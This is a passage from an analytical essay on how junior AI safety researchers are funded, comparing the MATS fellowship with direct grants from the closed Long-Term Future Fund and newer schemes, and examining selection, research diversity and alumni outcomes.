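Thomas-Walters considered MATS among the most transparent programs, but pointed out that 46% of alumni had answered its survey and that MATS combined the answers "possibly" and "probably" when reporting its effect. For example, 78% said their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS, but an answer of "possibly" is weak evidence that MATS made the difference.

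Only one of the 17, AI Safety Camp, had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The camp puts newcomers into project teams under a research mentor for a few weeks. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024) estimates that 5% to 10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers, and acknowledges that some of them might have done so anyway. The assessment was not entirely independent, because the camp's organisers commissioned it and Arb's two directors are alumni of the camp, as Holton and Yagudin disclose in their report. Holton investigated independently, but the directors and the organisers could comment before publication.

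Kidd thought that the camp had commissioned the study because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programs had less reason to commission one. He also doubted that an outside evaluator would necessarily do better than Coefficient Giving, because few people understand AI safety in enough detail to judge this work. When readers pushed back, he agreed that a capable independent team would be better, and said he would fund one himself if that were not an obvious conflict of interest.

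He was less keen on a randomised trial, in which MATS would admit some of its best applicants by lottery and track the rest. He expects AI to reach human-level generality within a few years, so he thinks every cohort matters, and he did not want to waste top mentors' time on slightly weaker fellows. The most important results also take 6 to 18 months to appear.

These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but they do not apply to Thomas-Walters's own proposal, which was to look up what happened to past applicants who narrowly missed a place. That would not change who gets in or require mentors to take anyone they had not chosen. A funder would learn less from it about the star fellows, who are never close to the cut-off. ML4Good has said it aims to publish a comparison group for its next cohort, and Kidd said MATS was working on an updated impact analysis.

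## What has happened to direct grants for individual researchers?

MATS used to have outsiders judge individual fellows. In 2023 and early 2024, MATS expected fellows who wanted an extension to seek funding elsewhere, usually from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy, and treated a successful application as a sign that the research was good. Since then, MATS has started paying for extensions itself and the LTFF has closed. Individuals can still get small grants, but from a scattered set of newer schemes, and some of the people who decide on those grants also run MATS or mentor there.

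### When extensions relied on outside grants

When a fellow applied for an extension, MATS executives considered the mentor's endorsement, the grade on the fellow's research plan, and whether the fellow had secured independent funding. Rocket and colleagues call independent funding an important input because "it provides external evaluation of scholars' research".

The program grant paid for the first ten weeks, and a direct grant typically paid the fellow for the next four months. MATS still provided a research manager and some of the mentor's time. Fellows who worked in London got their own bills for desk space, which MATS later said made extra administrative work for everyone.

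MATS also helped fellows apply for grants. Each fellow wrote a research plan halfway through the program, partly as practice for a grant proposal, and many reused parts of it in their LTFF applications. Thomas Larsen, an LTFF grantmaker, ran a workshop on how the fund made decisions. In summer 2023, 70% of fellows began the program unconfident about writing grant proposals, and 80% were confident by the end. The following winter's fellows also found proposal writing less of an obstacle by the end, but they worried more about funding than they had at the start.

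After the summer 2023 program, 33 fellows applied for an extension and MATS accepted 25. After the winter 2023–24 program, 50 applied for extension 5.1 and MATS accepted 36. From that winter cohort, 42 fellows applied to the LTFF and 30 got funding, so at least six of the 36 on the extension had no LTFF grant. They may have had money from Open Philanthropy or another source.

The LTFF could fit its grants closely to what a person needed. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, describe these three:

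- $1,500 to rent computing for experiments on whether models follow instructions in unfamiliar situations. It was the recipient's first technical safety project.
- $40,000 for six months' work on language-model tools for alignment researchers. The fund had been paying this person at the same rate for two years.
- $17,000 for independent research on the security of new biotechnology. The applicant had asked for a year's stipend, found most of the money elsewhere while the fund was deciding, and then asked only for the difference.

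The average grant in that period was about $38,000. The Long-Term Future Fund often offered new grantees without a track record roughly 70% of what it thought they could earn in industry. Two people doing similar research could therefore receive quite different stipends, unlike fellows in a MATS cohort. The $40,000 stipend works out to about $6,700 a month, compared with $4,800 at MATS that winter, although the MATS fellow also got housing.

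### Why did so many fellows get funded?

The LTFF funded 71% of the winter fellows who applied. From May 2023 to March 2024, it approved only 19% of all applications, or 24% excluding those it rejected without a full evaluation. Extension 5.1 began on 1 April 2024, so the fund probably decided on most of the fellows' applications near the end of that period or soon after. The overall figures may include some of them. If they include all 42, the success rate for everyone else was about 20%.

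The gap is too big to be luck, even with only 42 people. It's also unlikely to be because the fund was lenient about the fellows' subjects. Interpretability featured in 52% of that winter's final presentations, and the fund had announced stricter standards for one of the main kinds of interpretability research.

Pre-screening surely explains a lot of it. The fellows had already passed MATS's selection and spent ten weeks doing research under a mentor. They had preliminary results and a plan that MATS alumni had graded, and they knew roughly what the fund wanted. An ordinary applicant to the LTFF might have had none of these advantages.

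The fund may also have deferred to MATS. Its managers had only a few hours for each application, far too little time to learn what a mentor knew after watching someone work for ten weeks. If 21 of the 42 fellows had proposals good enough to fund on their own, and the fund approved nine weaker ones because it trusted MATS or the mentor, it would have funded 30. It would have funded the same number if 30 proposals had been good enough on their own, so the success rate can't show whether the fund deferred.

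Deferring would have been reasonable for the LTFF, but it would have made the fund's decision less useful to MATS, which already took the mentor's endorsement into account. If the same endorsement also persuaded the LTFF, MATS was partly counting one opinion twice. The fund turned down 12 fellows, so it was not approving everyone MATS sent. Comparing what those 12 did later with what the other 30 did would help only a little, since the grant itself gave the 30 more time to do research.

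The fund's decisions also depended on how much money it had. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the fund approved 37% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023, or 50% excluding desk rejections. The fund's rounder totals for the same period imply about 30%. The fund raised its bar for approval at the end of 2022 as funding for the field fell, and the bar peaked around September 2023, when the fund was short of cash. That summer it put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of grants that had cleared the bar. One person who had applied in April was still waiting for a reply four months later, after sending two emails.

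The extension after the summer 2023 program began on 18 September, around that peak. A fellow without a grant at that point might have had a weak proposal or might have applied to a fund that was low on money, and MATS could not easily tell which. A refusal in late 2023 was therefore weaker evidence against a fellow than one in early 2022 would have been.

### MATS starts paying

MATS seems to have started paying for extensions some time after extension 5.1, which still relied on outside grants in April 2024. Open Philanthropy awarded money for extended research that October, the general support grant followed in 2025, and MATS now funds extensions as a normal part of the program.

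Senior MATS staff therefore make the decision, with advice from the mentor and a selection committee. Even if the committee includes people from outside MATS, they are advising on how MATS should spend its money. An LTFF manager who backed a fellow gave up the chance to fund somebody else.

This must be a big improvement for fellows, who no longer have to write a grant application in the last weeks of a research project or wait, sometimes for months, for a reply. It also saves grantmakers some work. At the LTFF's average of 3.6 hours per application, applications from the 42 winter fellows would have taken about 150 hours.

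MATS doesn't seem to have become much less selective about extensions. The acceptance rate was 76% and then 72% under the old system, and is now above 80%. But each decision involves more money. A year's extension at the January 2027 rate would pay a stipend of $76,800, about twice the LTFF's average grant, and no outside funder has to approve the fellow first.

### The LTFF closes

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and 2026. Caleb Parikh, who led it at the end, explains the decision to close it in the fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. He and the other managers thought their other work was more valuable. He also thought full-time grantmakers struggle to develop deep views of their own because they spend too little time building organisations or doing technical work. Unlike Muehlhauser, he did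 not think a shortage of evaluators' hours was the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well.

He also cited the legal work for each grant, which fell to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that houses EA Funds. Many of the grants he was most excited about were legally awkward, and his first example was grants to individuals. These unusual grants took up a disproportionate amount of time, and he found himself considering only grants that CEA could manage. So even a fund set up to make small grants to individuals was under pressure to make fewer of them. A program grant avoids most of this trouble for the funder because the recipient is usually a charity.

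The LTFF had about $3.7 million left. It set aside roughly $2.8 million for existing applicants and other projects within its scope, mostly through a new platform called Lightcone Commons, and gave the rest to its successor at EA Funds. People with pending applications did not need to reapply. The managers said they would still consider those applications, and had already passed most of them to Lightcone Commons with the applicants' consent.

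### Where can an individual apply now?

The main options differ mostly in who has to be persuaded, and when.

| Scheme | Usual size of grant | When it takes applications | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund | $10,000 to $150,000 | Any time | Full-time staff at EA Funds |
| Manifund regranting | A few hundred dollars to $50,000 | Any time | Any one regrantor with money left |
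| grantmaking.ai | $5,000 to $50,000 | Summer 2026 round | Three reviewers |
| Lightcone Commons | No fixed size | Any time, with a round about every three months | Funders, guided by evaluators |

The Transformative AI Fund is the closest replacement for the LTFF. Its seed money, about $1 million, would pay for around 26 grants of the LTFF's average size, or about two months of grants at the LTFF's 2023–24 pace. EA Funds is trying to raise several times more and has warned applicants to expect slower answers in the first few months.

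Its priorities differ slightly from the LTFF's. EA Funds believes that the field has plenty of ways to develop people, including fellowships, and far fewer ways to start new organisations. Someone who wants six months' pay to continue a research project and doesn't plan to found anything can apply, but may not be the kind of applicant the fund most wants. The first quarterly report, due before the end of 2026, should make this clearer.

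Small donors also have less information to guide their giving than before. Giving What We Can, which assesses charities and funds for donors, explains in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it cannot apply its evaluation of the LTFF to a fund with a new team and scope. Longview is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund.

Manifund's regrantors work faster, since each can fund a project without asking a committee. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants in the year or so from April 2025, totaling about $2 million, or $14,000 each on average. Many were tiny, such as $900 for a student to present a paper at a conference. The biggest sums went to organisations, including $365,000 to Forethought, a research group. Only a few grants look like the salary grants the LTFF used to make. One person received $32,000 for a three-month career transition, and another received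 two payments of $10,000 for three months of full-time work on testing software.

Small grants like these can matter a lot. In 2023 a regrantor paid $7,200 for five weeks of research on AI consciousness by someone who would otherwise have been applying for jobs. A year later the researcher founded an organisation that has since raised more than $2 million. *Regranting in 2026*, the Manifund fundraising appeal that describes this case, picks out the best results from three years of grants, and most of the other grants probably led to much less. Manifund was asking for at least $2 million to run the program again, so its future size depends on donors.

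The grantmaking.ai round offered $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Brooks (2026) announced it on 29 June in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* and promised decisions by 28 July. Applicants did not need a legal entity, and reviewers would judge proposals for career changes and exploratory work by what the applicant had already done. Manifund, which handles the payments, recorded 18 grants worth $557,800 in less than three weeks, with another eight on offer. They included a postdoctoral project on verifying how companies train AI, but also a hackathon and a student program. If the round went well, the organisers hoped to give away about $1 million a month.

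One commenter on the announcement volunteered on AI safety projects alongside a full-time job. They wrote that a $5,000 grant would make no difference to them, but that they would like to leave the job if several funders together pledged enough to live on. Brooks told them to ask for the smallest amount that would let them quit, for example $30,000 for six months. That is good advice, though it makes the plan depend on one decision. Another reply said there seemed to be more money available than great applicants.

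Lightcone Commons also accepts applications from individuals, and said it expected to distribute about $20 million in its first round. Evaluators rank the projects, and each funder chooses which evaluators to follow and how closely. One researcher's request for a few months' pay will compete for attention with much larger requests from established organisations, though most of the old LTFF applications are in the same pool.

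Coefficient Giving also funds individuals. Under its old name, it and the LTFF were the two usual outside funders of MATS extensions, and it was still making grants to individuals in 2024. But its staff are so short of time that a junior researcher would be unwise to count on it for funding.

Direct grants are not necessarily easier to get than a fellowship place. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that Scott Alexander's annual grants program, which is open to projects on almost any subject, funded 42 of 654 applications, or just over 6%. MATS made offers at a similar rate for summer 2026. Some of the rejected ideas were good, but nobody could evaluate them in enough depth.

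The new schemes also share decision-makers with MATS and with each other. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, made about a quarter of the 146 Manifund grants, nearly all of them for $10,000 or less. He was also one of the three reviewers for grantmaking.ai, and the other two, Gavin Leech and Marcus Abramovitch, are also Manifund regrantors. In May 2026 Neel Nanda used $19,000 of his regranting budget to fund a project that, according to its title, is part of his own MATS stream.

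These people are presumably in demand because they know the field well. Kidd doesn't personally choose most MATS fellows, so an applicant turned down by a mentor could still impress him. But an applicant who tries MATS, then a Manifund regrantor, then grantmaking.ai may be getting fewer independent opinions than it appears. The Transformative AI Fund, which has its own full-time staff, is more independent, although Parikh advises it.

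### Who still needs a direct grant?

The MATS fellows most likely to have needed a direct grant if the program had not existed are those who would have done independent research, though some of them might have lived on savings. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they would most likely be doing without the program, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% said independent research with one, which together is about 23 of the 63 fellows.

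A fellowship only postpones this problem for people who want to remain independent. Most of those considering independent research at the end of extension 5.1 worried about its stability, and some fellows mentioned the cost of computing and having to rely on grants. Only 16 people answered that survey, but the researcher with the $40,000 stipend did have to renew it every six months. During that time, the researcher and some collaborators published widely noticed work on finding interpretable features inside language models. Linchuan Zhang, one of the fund's managers, considered this line of research among the most meaningful advances of 2023, though a senior safety researcher told the fund that Anthropic's version was much more valuable.

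Other people can't move to Berkeley or London. MATS says that the United States typically limits visits by non-citizens to three months, which is just long enough for the main program. Britain allows up to six months for independent research, which is one reason so many extension fellows have gone to London. Even so, nearly half of the fellows in the 5.1 extension worked remotely, mainly for visa or personal reasons. They could do so because they had already completed the main program, where only five of the 63 fellows were entirely remote. Someone with young children, or a passport that makes visas difficult, may never be able to attend the main program, but a direct grant can usually pay them where they already live.

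People for whom no suitable mentor exists are harder to count, since many of them presumably never apply. A fellowship can take someone only if a mentor wants to supervise the work, and some work is poorly suited to supervision. The person who received $17,000 for biotechnology research needed to work discreetly, without the pressure to publish that comes with an academic post. Zhang relied on outside advisors more than he would have liked when judging the proposal, but he thought it might have been the fund's best biosecurity grant of the year. The Transformative AI Fund supports biosecurity only where it overlaps with AI, so the same applicant would now have to show that overlap or find another funder.

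## What does bundling do to the range of research?

The biotechnology project got its $17,000 because one fund decided to back it. A researcher with an unusual idea doesn't have to convince the whole field if one funder believes in it. Bundling may leave fewer funders to approach. When one program chooses the researchers whom several funders used to judge separately, an idea the program turns down may have no other source of funding, and the field could end up working on a narrower set of problems.

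### Five funders or one

Suppose each of five funders has a 20% chance of approving an unusual proposal, and they decide independently. The chance that all five reject it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one funds it is about 67%. If a single program decides, the chance is 20%.

The gap shrinks when funders think alike. To see how quickly, suppose that for a share r of proposals all the funders give the same answer, perhaps because they ask the same people for advice, and that they decide independently on the rest. The correlation between any two funders' decisions is then r. With n funders, the chance of at least one approval is:

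- r × 0.20 + (1 − r) × (1 − 0.8ⁿ)

| Correlation between funders (r) | Two funders | Three funders | Five funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 49% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 32% | 42% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 34% | 44% |
| 0.75 | 24% | 27% | 32% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Extra funders help bad proposals too. If each of five independent funders has a 5% chance of approving a weak proposal by mistake, at least one will approve it about 23% of the time.

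Five funders with the same total budget as one can't support more people, because each has less to spend and has to be choosier. But splitting the budget changes who gets the money, because a proposal can then succeed if one funder loves it, whereas a single program that averages several opinions favours proposals that nobody much dislikes.

### How many funders were there?

Junior AI safety researchers probably never had five independent funders. In 2023 they usually had two, the LTFF and Open Philanthropy, with Manifund's regrantors as a smaller third option. Those two were not fully independent, because Open Philanthropy had given money to the LTFF, and Open Philanthropy had little time to make small grants itself. With two funders whose decisions have a correlation of 0.5, the unusual proposal has a 28% chance of being funded. Replacing them with a single program would lower that chance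 by 8 percentage points, compared with 47 in the example with five independent funders.

A critic who had run an AI policy advocacy group argued that the funders' staff are too similar. The critic looked up the AI safety grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the LTFF and SFF, and found nobody who had worked as a grantmaker outside effective altruism, the movement behind much of the field's funding. Many had done some safety research, run a small organisation within the movement, and then started making grants. The critic also complained that these funders do not score applications against written criteria, so they may not notice when they are following their own tastes.

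The critic had a stake in this, having run a group that depended on such donors and never learned exactly what they expected. People with a shared background also don't necessarily make the same decisions. The judges Baig, Joren and Benton recruited often disagreed about individual proposals, and funders may do so too while largely agreeing on which questions matter. Written criteria would make funders' reasons easier to check, but if they all adopted the same criteria, they would become even more alike.

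A program grant does not stop anyone from applying for a direct grant. If direct funders carry on as before, a new fellowship gives an unusual applicant one more chance. The range of research narrows only if program grants replace direct ones. MATS grew while the LTFF was winding down, but the LTFF's managers gave reasons other than MATS's growth for closing it.

### What separate mentors restore

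Dozens of mentors at MATS make their own choices, so the program doesn't really act as a single filter. In summer 2026, its streams made about 257 rankings. If these had been spread at random among the 1,059 people who applied to streams, about 230 people would have received at least one. The actual number was 189, so the streams' choices overlapped more than they would have by chance, but the streams did not all favor the same few applicants. Part of the spread comes from applicants choosing different streams.

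Streams also select for different skills. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* estimates how each skill affected an applicant's chances with three families of streams, holding the other skills constant. An applicant one standard deviation better at mathematics had about 3.2 times the odds of being ranked by an interpretability stream, but only 1.2 times the odds of being ranked by a control or oversight stream. Better soft skills raised the odds by almost 60% with control and oversight streams, but lowered them by about a third with streams that test models for dangerous capabilities.

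These estimates are rough, since no family ranked more than 60 people. MATS also writes that control streams counted mathematics heavily against applicants, but its own estimate is slightly positive. Still, someone who looks weak to one family of streams can clearly look strong to another.

This variety only helps people who reach the mentors. Suppose an unusual applicant has a 20% chance of passing the central score and then a 20% chance with each of five independent mentors. The chance that at least one mentor accepts them is 67%, so their overall chance is 20% of that, or about 13%. More mentors would raise it a little, but never above 20%. MATS had three other routes to the mentor stage, but most people who got there did so on their scores.

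MATS has also measured whether applicants share its view of the risks. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, the summer 2026 application asked people to rank AI risks, and MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched a reference ordering. The composite formula for the empirical track does not include this score. If reviewers relied on it, applicants who think the field has its priorities wrong would find it harder to get in.

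Applicants also need a mentor whose agenda has room for their idea. MATS chooses mentors largely by averaging its advisors' ratings, which combines several judgments into a single decision. A researcher whom four advisors rate 10, 9, 3 and 2 averages only 6 despite having two strong supporters. Someone with four 7s meets the usual standard for acceptance, even if no advisor is especially enthusiastic. MATS does accept some people with averages between 5 and 7 to make its research more varied. Without that exception, researchers who divide the experts would rarely become mentors.

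How much freedom an admitted fellow has depends on the stream. One biosecurity mentor listed in MATS's *Autumn 2026* gives fellows wide latitude to choose a project and welcomes ideas the mentor has not thought of. Those running a stream on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, set the project's direction themselves. In winter 2023–24, mentors most commonly shaped a fellow's project without dictating it.

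### The topic mix at MATS

MATS has already had to correct an imbalance. Rocket and colleagues report that 37% of fellows' talks in winter 2023–24 featured mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network. Interpretability as a whole took up all of the first day of the two-day symposium. Kidd counted 44% of the fellows as working on interpretability, compared with 18% on evaluations and demonstrations of what models can do, 17% on oversight or control, 8% on agent foundations and 3% on formal verification.

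The mix of research can change quickly. In the previous cohort, only about a fifth of final projects had involved mechanistic interpretability and a third evaluations or demonstrations. One reader thought even those shares were about twice what they should be, and worried that MATS was favouring work with quick, visible results over speculative research. MATS replied that research which often "touches reality" usually has the highest expected value, and that it supported speculative agendas partly as a hedge.

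After the winter cohort, MATS decided to reduce the share of mechanistic interpretability research and add more work on evaluations, oversight and control. For winter 2024–25, it accepted relatively few of the interpretability researchers who applied as mentors. By summer 2026, it counted 8 interpretability streams among the 34 in its empirical track, compared with 11 on dangerous capabilities and 13 on control and oversight. One stream is in two of these groups, and the count excludes Neel Nanda's large interpretability stream.

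The correction seems to have worked, though streams vary in size and can't be compared directly with talks. Control and oversight now make up about the same share of empirical streams as mechanistic interpretability once did of talks. If MATS is wrong about control, the mistake will affect dozens of people at a time.

A single program has the advantage of seeing the whole mix of projects. Separate grantmakers could each fund a sensible interpretability project without realising how many others had done the same. MATS considers how a mentor's work would complement that of the others, whether an agenda could lead to a new way of thinking about the problem, and whether the mentor already has a good supply of students or staff. A large direct funder could also consider the whole mix, and the LTFF raised its standards for one kind of interpretability research.

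Rocket and colleagues warned that MATS could accidentally steer the field when it had about 60 fellows per cohort and the field had about 500 technical researchers. With two cohorts a year, its annual intake equaled 24% of the field. MATS now supports about 300 fellows a year, equal to 21% of the 1,400 people who Marcus Abramovitch estimated work full time on AI safety. His estimate includes non-technical staff and may be too low, but MATS's influence on the field's direction has probably not shrunk.

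A program can also use its influence to start new lines of work. One mentor credited an early MATS cohort with "the whole line of steering vectors", a method of changing a model's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity. MATS says it helped pioneer the method. A beginner working alone might have had the same idea, but would have found it harder to get others to work on it.

### Who got offers in 2026

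The shares below come from MATS's counts for summer 2026. They add up to more than 100% because applicants could choose more than one track.

| Track ticked | Applicants | Share of applicants | Offers | Share of offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 76% | 107 | 85% |
| Theory | 687 | 31% | 36 | 29% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 20% | 17 | 13% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 17% | 20 | 16% |
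| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 13% | 6 | 5% |

The selected group was somewhat more empirical than the applicants. The shares for compute infrastructure and for policy and strategy fell most in relative terms. Theory kept most of its share, and mentors ranked a larger share of the theory applicants who reached them (33%) than of the empirical ones (23%). But fewer than half of the ranked theory applicants got an offer, compared with 73% of the empirical ones, which suggests that theory places were scarce. The table doesn't show what people ended up working on, since someone who ticked both theory and empirical may have joined a stream that only runs experiments.

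Kidd has said that MATS is moving from theoretical towards empirical mentors and agendas. He thinks that the share of fellows who are good at developing new theoretical ideas has fallen, but that their number has generally risen as the program has grown.

Some people close to the program think it has also become too narrow by leaving little room for open-ended thinking. At a recent poster session, one mentor found that most projects seemed to be fairly shallow investigations. Fellows need something to show for three months' work, so they may prefer a safer project even when their mentor wants them to spend the time thinking. For the next cohort, this mentor chose people who seemed happy to think without producing much. An applicant new to AI wrote that most mentors wanted to test specific hypotheses, and that it was very hard to find one with room for someone who wanted to think about intelligence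 more generally.

MATS still has plenty of unusual streams. In summer 2026 it offered one on the conditions under which people can justifiably trust an AI system, for applicants with both philosophical and mathematical skill. Its empirical streams include one on using ideas from statistical physics to explain how networks learn, and another on making models better at philosophical questions with no clear right answer. The autumn 2026 program added tracks for biosecurity and for founding organisations. One of the biosecurity streams covers protective equipment and shelters against engineered pathogens, so MATS now supports some work that the Transformative AI Fund would probably consider outside its scope.

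### Do funders choose the mentors?

After the summer 2023 program, Kidd wrote that the mentor portfolio was "somewhat conditioned on the preferences of our funders". He said MATS largely agreed with those preferences but wanted additional funders so it could support more speculative work. MATS turned away only about two people who were interested in mentoring that summer, so funders' preferences cannot have excluded many people who came forward, though they may have affected whom MATS approached.

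Funders could influence the choice in several ways, including through the size of each cohort's grant and the grantmakers among MATS's advisors. MATS's *Jake Mendel* page lists Mendel, a Coefficient Giving program officer for technical AI safety, as a mentor. General support has probably weakened this influence without ending it.

A lack of willing mentors can also narrow the range. When a commenter called Akash, who works on AI policy, argued that MATS should support much more governance research, Kidd replied that it had tried. MATS approached seven governance and strategy researchers for summer 2023, and only one was interested. It approached 25 for the next two cohorts, and seven were interested. Kidd thought that other fellowships, such as GovAI and ERA, had already recruited many of the available mentors. He also suspected that some governance researchers did not want to associate with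 a program so closely linked to Berkeley's LessWrong community.

Akash pointed out that about two thirds of ERA's fellows were going to work on governance or technical governance that year. ERA was similar in length to MATS but had made a very different choice, so the mix at MATS did not simply reflect who wanted to enter the field.

### Where do the mentors work?

MATS's call for the January 2027 cohort names three frontier AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), along with Redwood Research and the AI Futures Project. The share of all mentors who work at frontier companies is harder to determine. Figures that Kidd gave in the comments on the review by Rocket and colleagues imply that about a third of fellows in winter 2023–24 had a mentor at one.

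Anthropic's presence is the easiest to see. MATS's *Anthropic* lists 11 mentors from the company in a single stream. Ten of them work on how and why models become misaligned, and nine on control and monitoring. Three also work on interpretability, and two on the welfare of AI systems, an unconventional topic. Applicants submit one application for all 11 mentors, so they don't get 11 separate chances to be noticed. Fellows can choose between projects once they arrive.

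Akash worried that people may choose the research done at AI companies because they want jobs there, and not only want the jobs because they like the research. Fellows who would otherwise have had more unusual interests could then drift towards whatever the companies are hiring for. Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind and acknowledged his bias, replied that company safety teams do good work and that some alignment research needs direct access to frontier models.

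Both points seem partly right, but neither is a reason for philanthropists to pay for the fellows. According to its own criteria, MATS may add little by supporting a mentor who already has good ways to recruit. Large AI companies can hire people, and Anthropic runs its own fellowship. An independent theorist with no budget probably needs a funded fellow more. The case for company mentors is stronger if they would otherwise do much less mentoring, or if the research is public and useful to everyone.

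A company's researchers may also be less interested in some questions, such as how to regulate their employer. Programs outside the companies can study those questions, as GovAI does, if they have funding.

### Do insiders have an advantage?

Applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation did much better in summer 2026. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 19.6% of them, compared with 7.2% of everyone else. Streams ranked 4.4% of applicants with a referee from an industry outside AI, which was below average.

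Much of this gap may reflect experience rather than favouritism towards insiders. Applicants with a referee from a safety organisation have usually done some safety work already, and streams understandably value that. The early cuts, which MATS made before any mentor could read the references, seem to explain little of the gap. Ranked applicants were about 16 percentage points more likely than unranked ones to have such a referee across the whole pool, and still about 14 points more likely among empirical applicants who reached the mentors.

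Most of the applicants mentors wanted were still outsiders. Of the 189 ranked applicants, 140 had no referee from a safety organisation.

The case for giving insiders an advantage is weaker if they don't do better research afterwards. MATS found that, for its winter 2026 cohort, having a safety referee added nothing to reviewers' scores as a predictor of later ratings. The highest-rated group had referees from sciences other than AI, and averaged 7.90 against 7.38 for the rest. That group had only nine people, so this proves very little, but there is no sign that people from other fields do worse once admitted.

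MATS recommends showing mentors more prominently which applicants have a referee in the field. That would save mentors time but also make their choices more alike. A newcomer with an unusual idea is also less likely to know anyone at a safety organisation.

### Can other programs fill the gaps?

The PIBBSS Fellowship is a good test because it looks for people and ideas that most safety programs would miss. In 2024, it brought 12 people to London, typically with a PhD or more experience, and paired them with mentors from AI alignment. One was an assistant professor of mathematics who moved into the theory of how neural networks learn. Another was a biomedical researcher who found unexpected patterns in how features inside language models appear together. Others proposed experiments on whether language models could be conscious, studied how cooperation evolves among these models, or tried to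 clarify basic concepts such as agency. One fellow was a journalist preparing to write about AI safety.

Several of these people would have struggled under MATS's 2026 scoring system, which marks down research experience that is only distantly related to a stream. PIBBSS treats that distance as a reason to take them. This difference in selection criteria matters more than the number of programs. If an unusual applicant has a 2% chance at each of five similar fellowships, the chance of at least one offer is under 10%, even if the fellowships decide independently. If four of them are replaced by one program that favors unusual applicants and gives this applicant a 30% chance, the total rises to about 31%.

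The results were encouraging, though most of the evidence comes from the program itself. Six of eight mentors rated the outcomes at least 7 out of 10, and one fellow received a postdoctoral offer as a direct result. Several others found a way to continue their research in universities or research organisations.

But PIBBSS faced some of the same pressures as MATS. About half of its 2024 projects were on language models, and it reported more work with current AI systems than the year before. It had also started to focus on more concrete research directions. One mentor praised "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp", the topic that MATS had just decided to cut back. PIBBSS said that future cohorts needed a better balance between technical and theoretical work.

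PIBBSS's funding was also much less secure than MATS's. Funders of its 2024 fellowship included SFF, the LTFF, the Foresight Institute and the Cooperative AI Fund. The first three also funded MATS that year. The LTFF has since closed, and Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of MATS's money, paid for the 2025 PIBBSS fellowship. PIBBSS can accept an applicant whom MATS turned down, but both programs now depend to some extent on the same people continuing to think each is worth funding.

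PIBBSS can offset only a small part of any narrowing at MATS, because it is much smaller. Going by the 2025 grant, a funder worried about the range of research could pay for a second program like PIBBSS for less than $2 million a year. That is less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures gave MATS in 2025, and it would need only one more grant investigation.

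## What happens to fellows when the stipend ends?

During a fellowship, the program handles the funding. Once the stipend ends, fellows have to find their own job, PhD place or grant, usually at about the same time as the rest of their cohort.

MATS fellows in winter 2023–24 became more confident about writing grant proposals, but more of them named funding as a career obstacle at the end of the program than at the start. Publication record was the only obstacle that more fellows named. Rocket and colleagues were not surprised by the increase in funding concerns, because fellows had just received a grant for the program when MATS first asked about obstacles. They also thought that fewer mentors had hired their fellows immediately after the program than in the previous summer.

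The mentors thought that 23 of the 56 fellows they evaluated could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team within a year if they wanted one, and that 43 could write a first-author paper for a top conference.

### Five months after an extension

Of that winter's fellows, 36 went on to the four-month extension, 5.1, which ended in July 2024. About five months later, MATS heard from 18 of them through surveys and interviews. It published percentages, which convert to these numbers:

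| Situation in December 2024 | Fellows |
|---|---|
| Independent research | 6 |
| PhD | 4 |
| No job | 3 |
| Job at a safety organisation | 1 or 3 |
| Building skills in industry, outside AI safety | 1 |
| Co-founded a safety organisation | 1 |

The fourth row is uncertain because MATS gives conflicting figures. Its summary puts 6% of the group (one person) at technical safety organisations, while the body of the text puts about 17% (three people) at established organisations. Three seems more likely because the rows then add up to the full group of 18.

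MATS counted any paid position as employment, including one in academia or on another program. It described the three unemployed alumni as a partial failure to prepare fellows for life after the program. With only 18 replies, the true unemployment rate among people like these could be anywhere from about 4% to 41%. The half of the group that didn't reply may also have been doing better or worse.

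Almost everyone had hoped to join an existing safety organisation, and many had hoped to join a frontier AI company. MATS found no clear case of someone who planned to join a frontier company and did so. One person joined one in a technical job outside safety, and at least one who had aimed for a frontier company was unemployed. These results suggest that fellows whom mentors consider good enough for a job may still have trouble getting hired. They do not prove the mentors wrong, because the mentors' forecast was for a full year and some of the strongest fellows may have found jobs without doing the extension.

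### Why is it hard to get hired?

Organisations in the field say they are desperate for staff, while people who have retrained for it say they cannot find work. Ryan Kidd of MATS tried to explain this in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year and that FAR.AI, a nonprofit, was doubling. Hiring managers told MATS that they needed staff and had the money to hire them, but that applicants were not good enough.

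Kidd thinks the main constraint is management. One person on the Anthropic team had 18 people reporting to them, he said, and a team growing that fast wants recruits who can soon supervise others. Someone with a moderate amount of retraining may be able to do useful research but still not be worth the extra supervision. He expects this to get worse as AI tools take over more of the coding and as management skills become scarcer.

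According to *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, internal headcount limits also kept some large organisations from growing, even when they clearly had room for more people, though extreme selectivity was the more common problem.

If Kidd is right, training more beginners will relieve the shortage only slowly. A few months under a mentor can give someone a paper and a trusted reference, which Kidd considers necessary to get hired, but much less practice at running a team. At the end of extension 5.1, most fellows who answered a survey worried about their technical readiness, including the three to five years of engineering experience that top AI companies wanted. A few wondered whether another round of MATS was their best realistic option.

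### What the alumni surveys found

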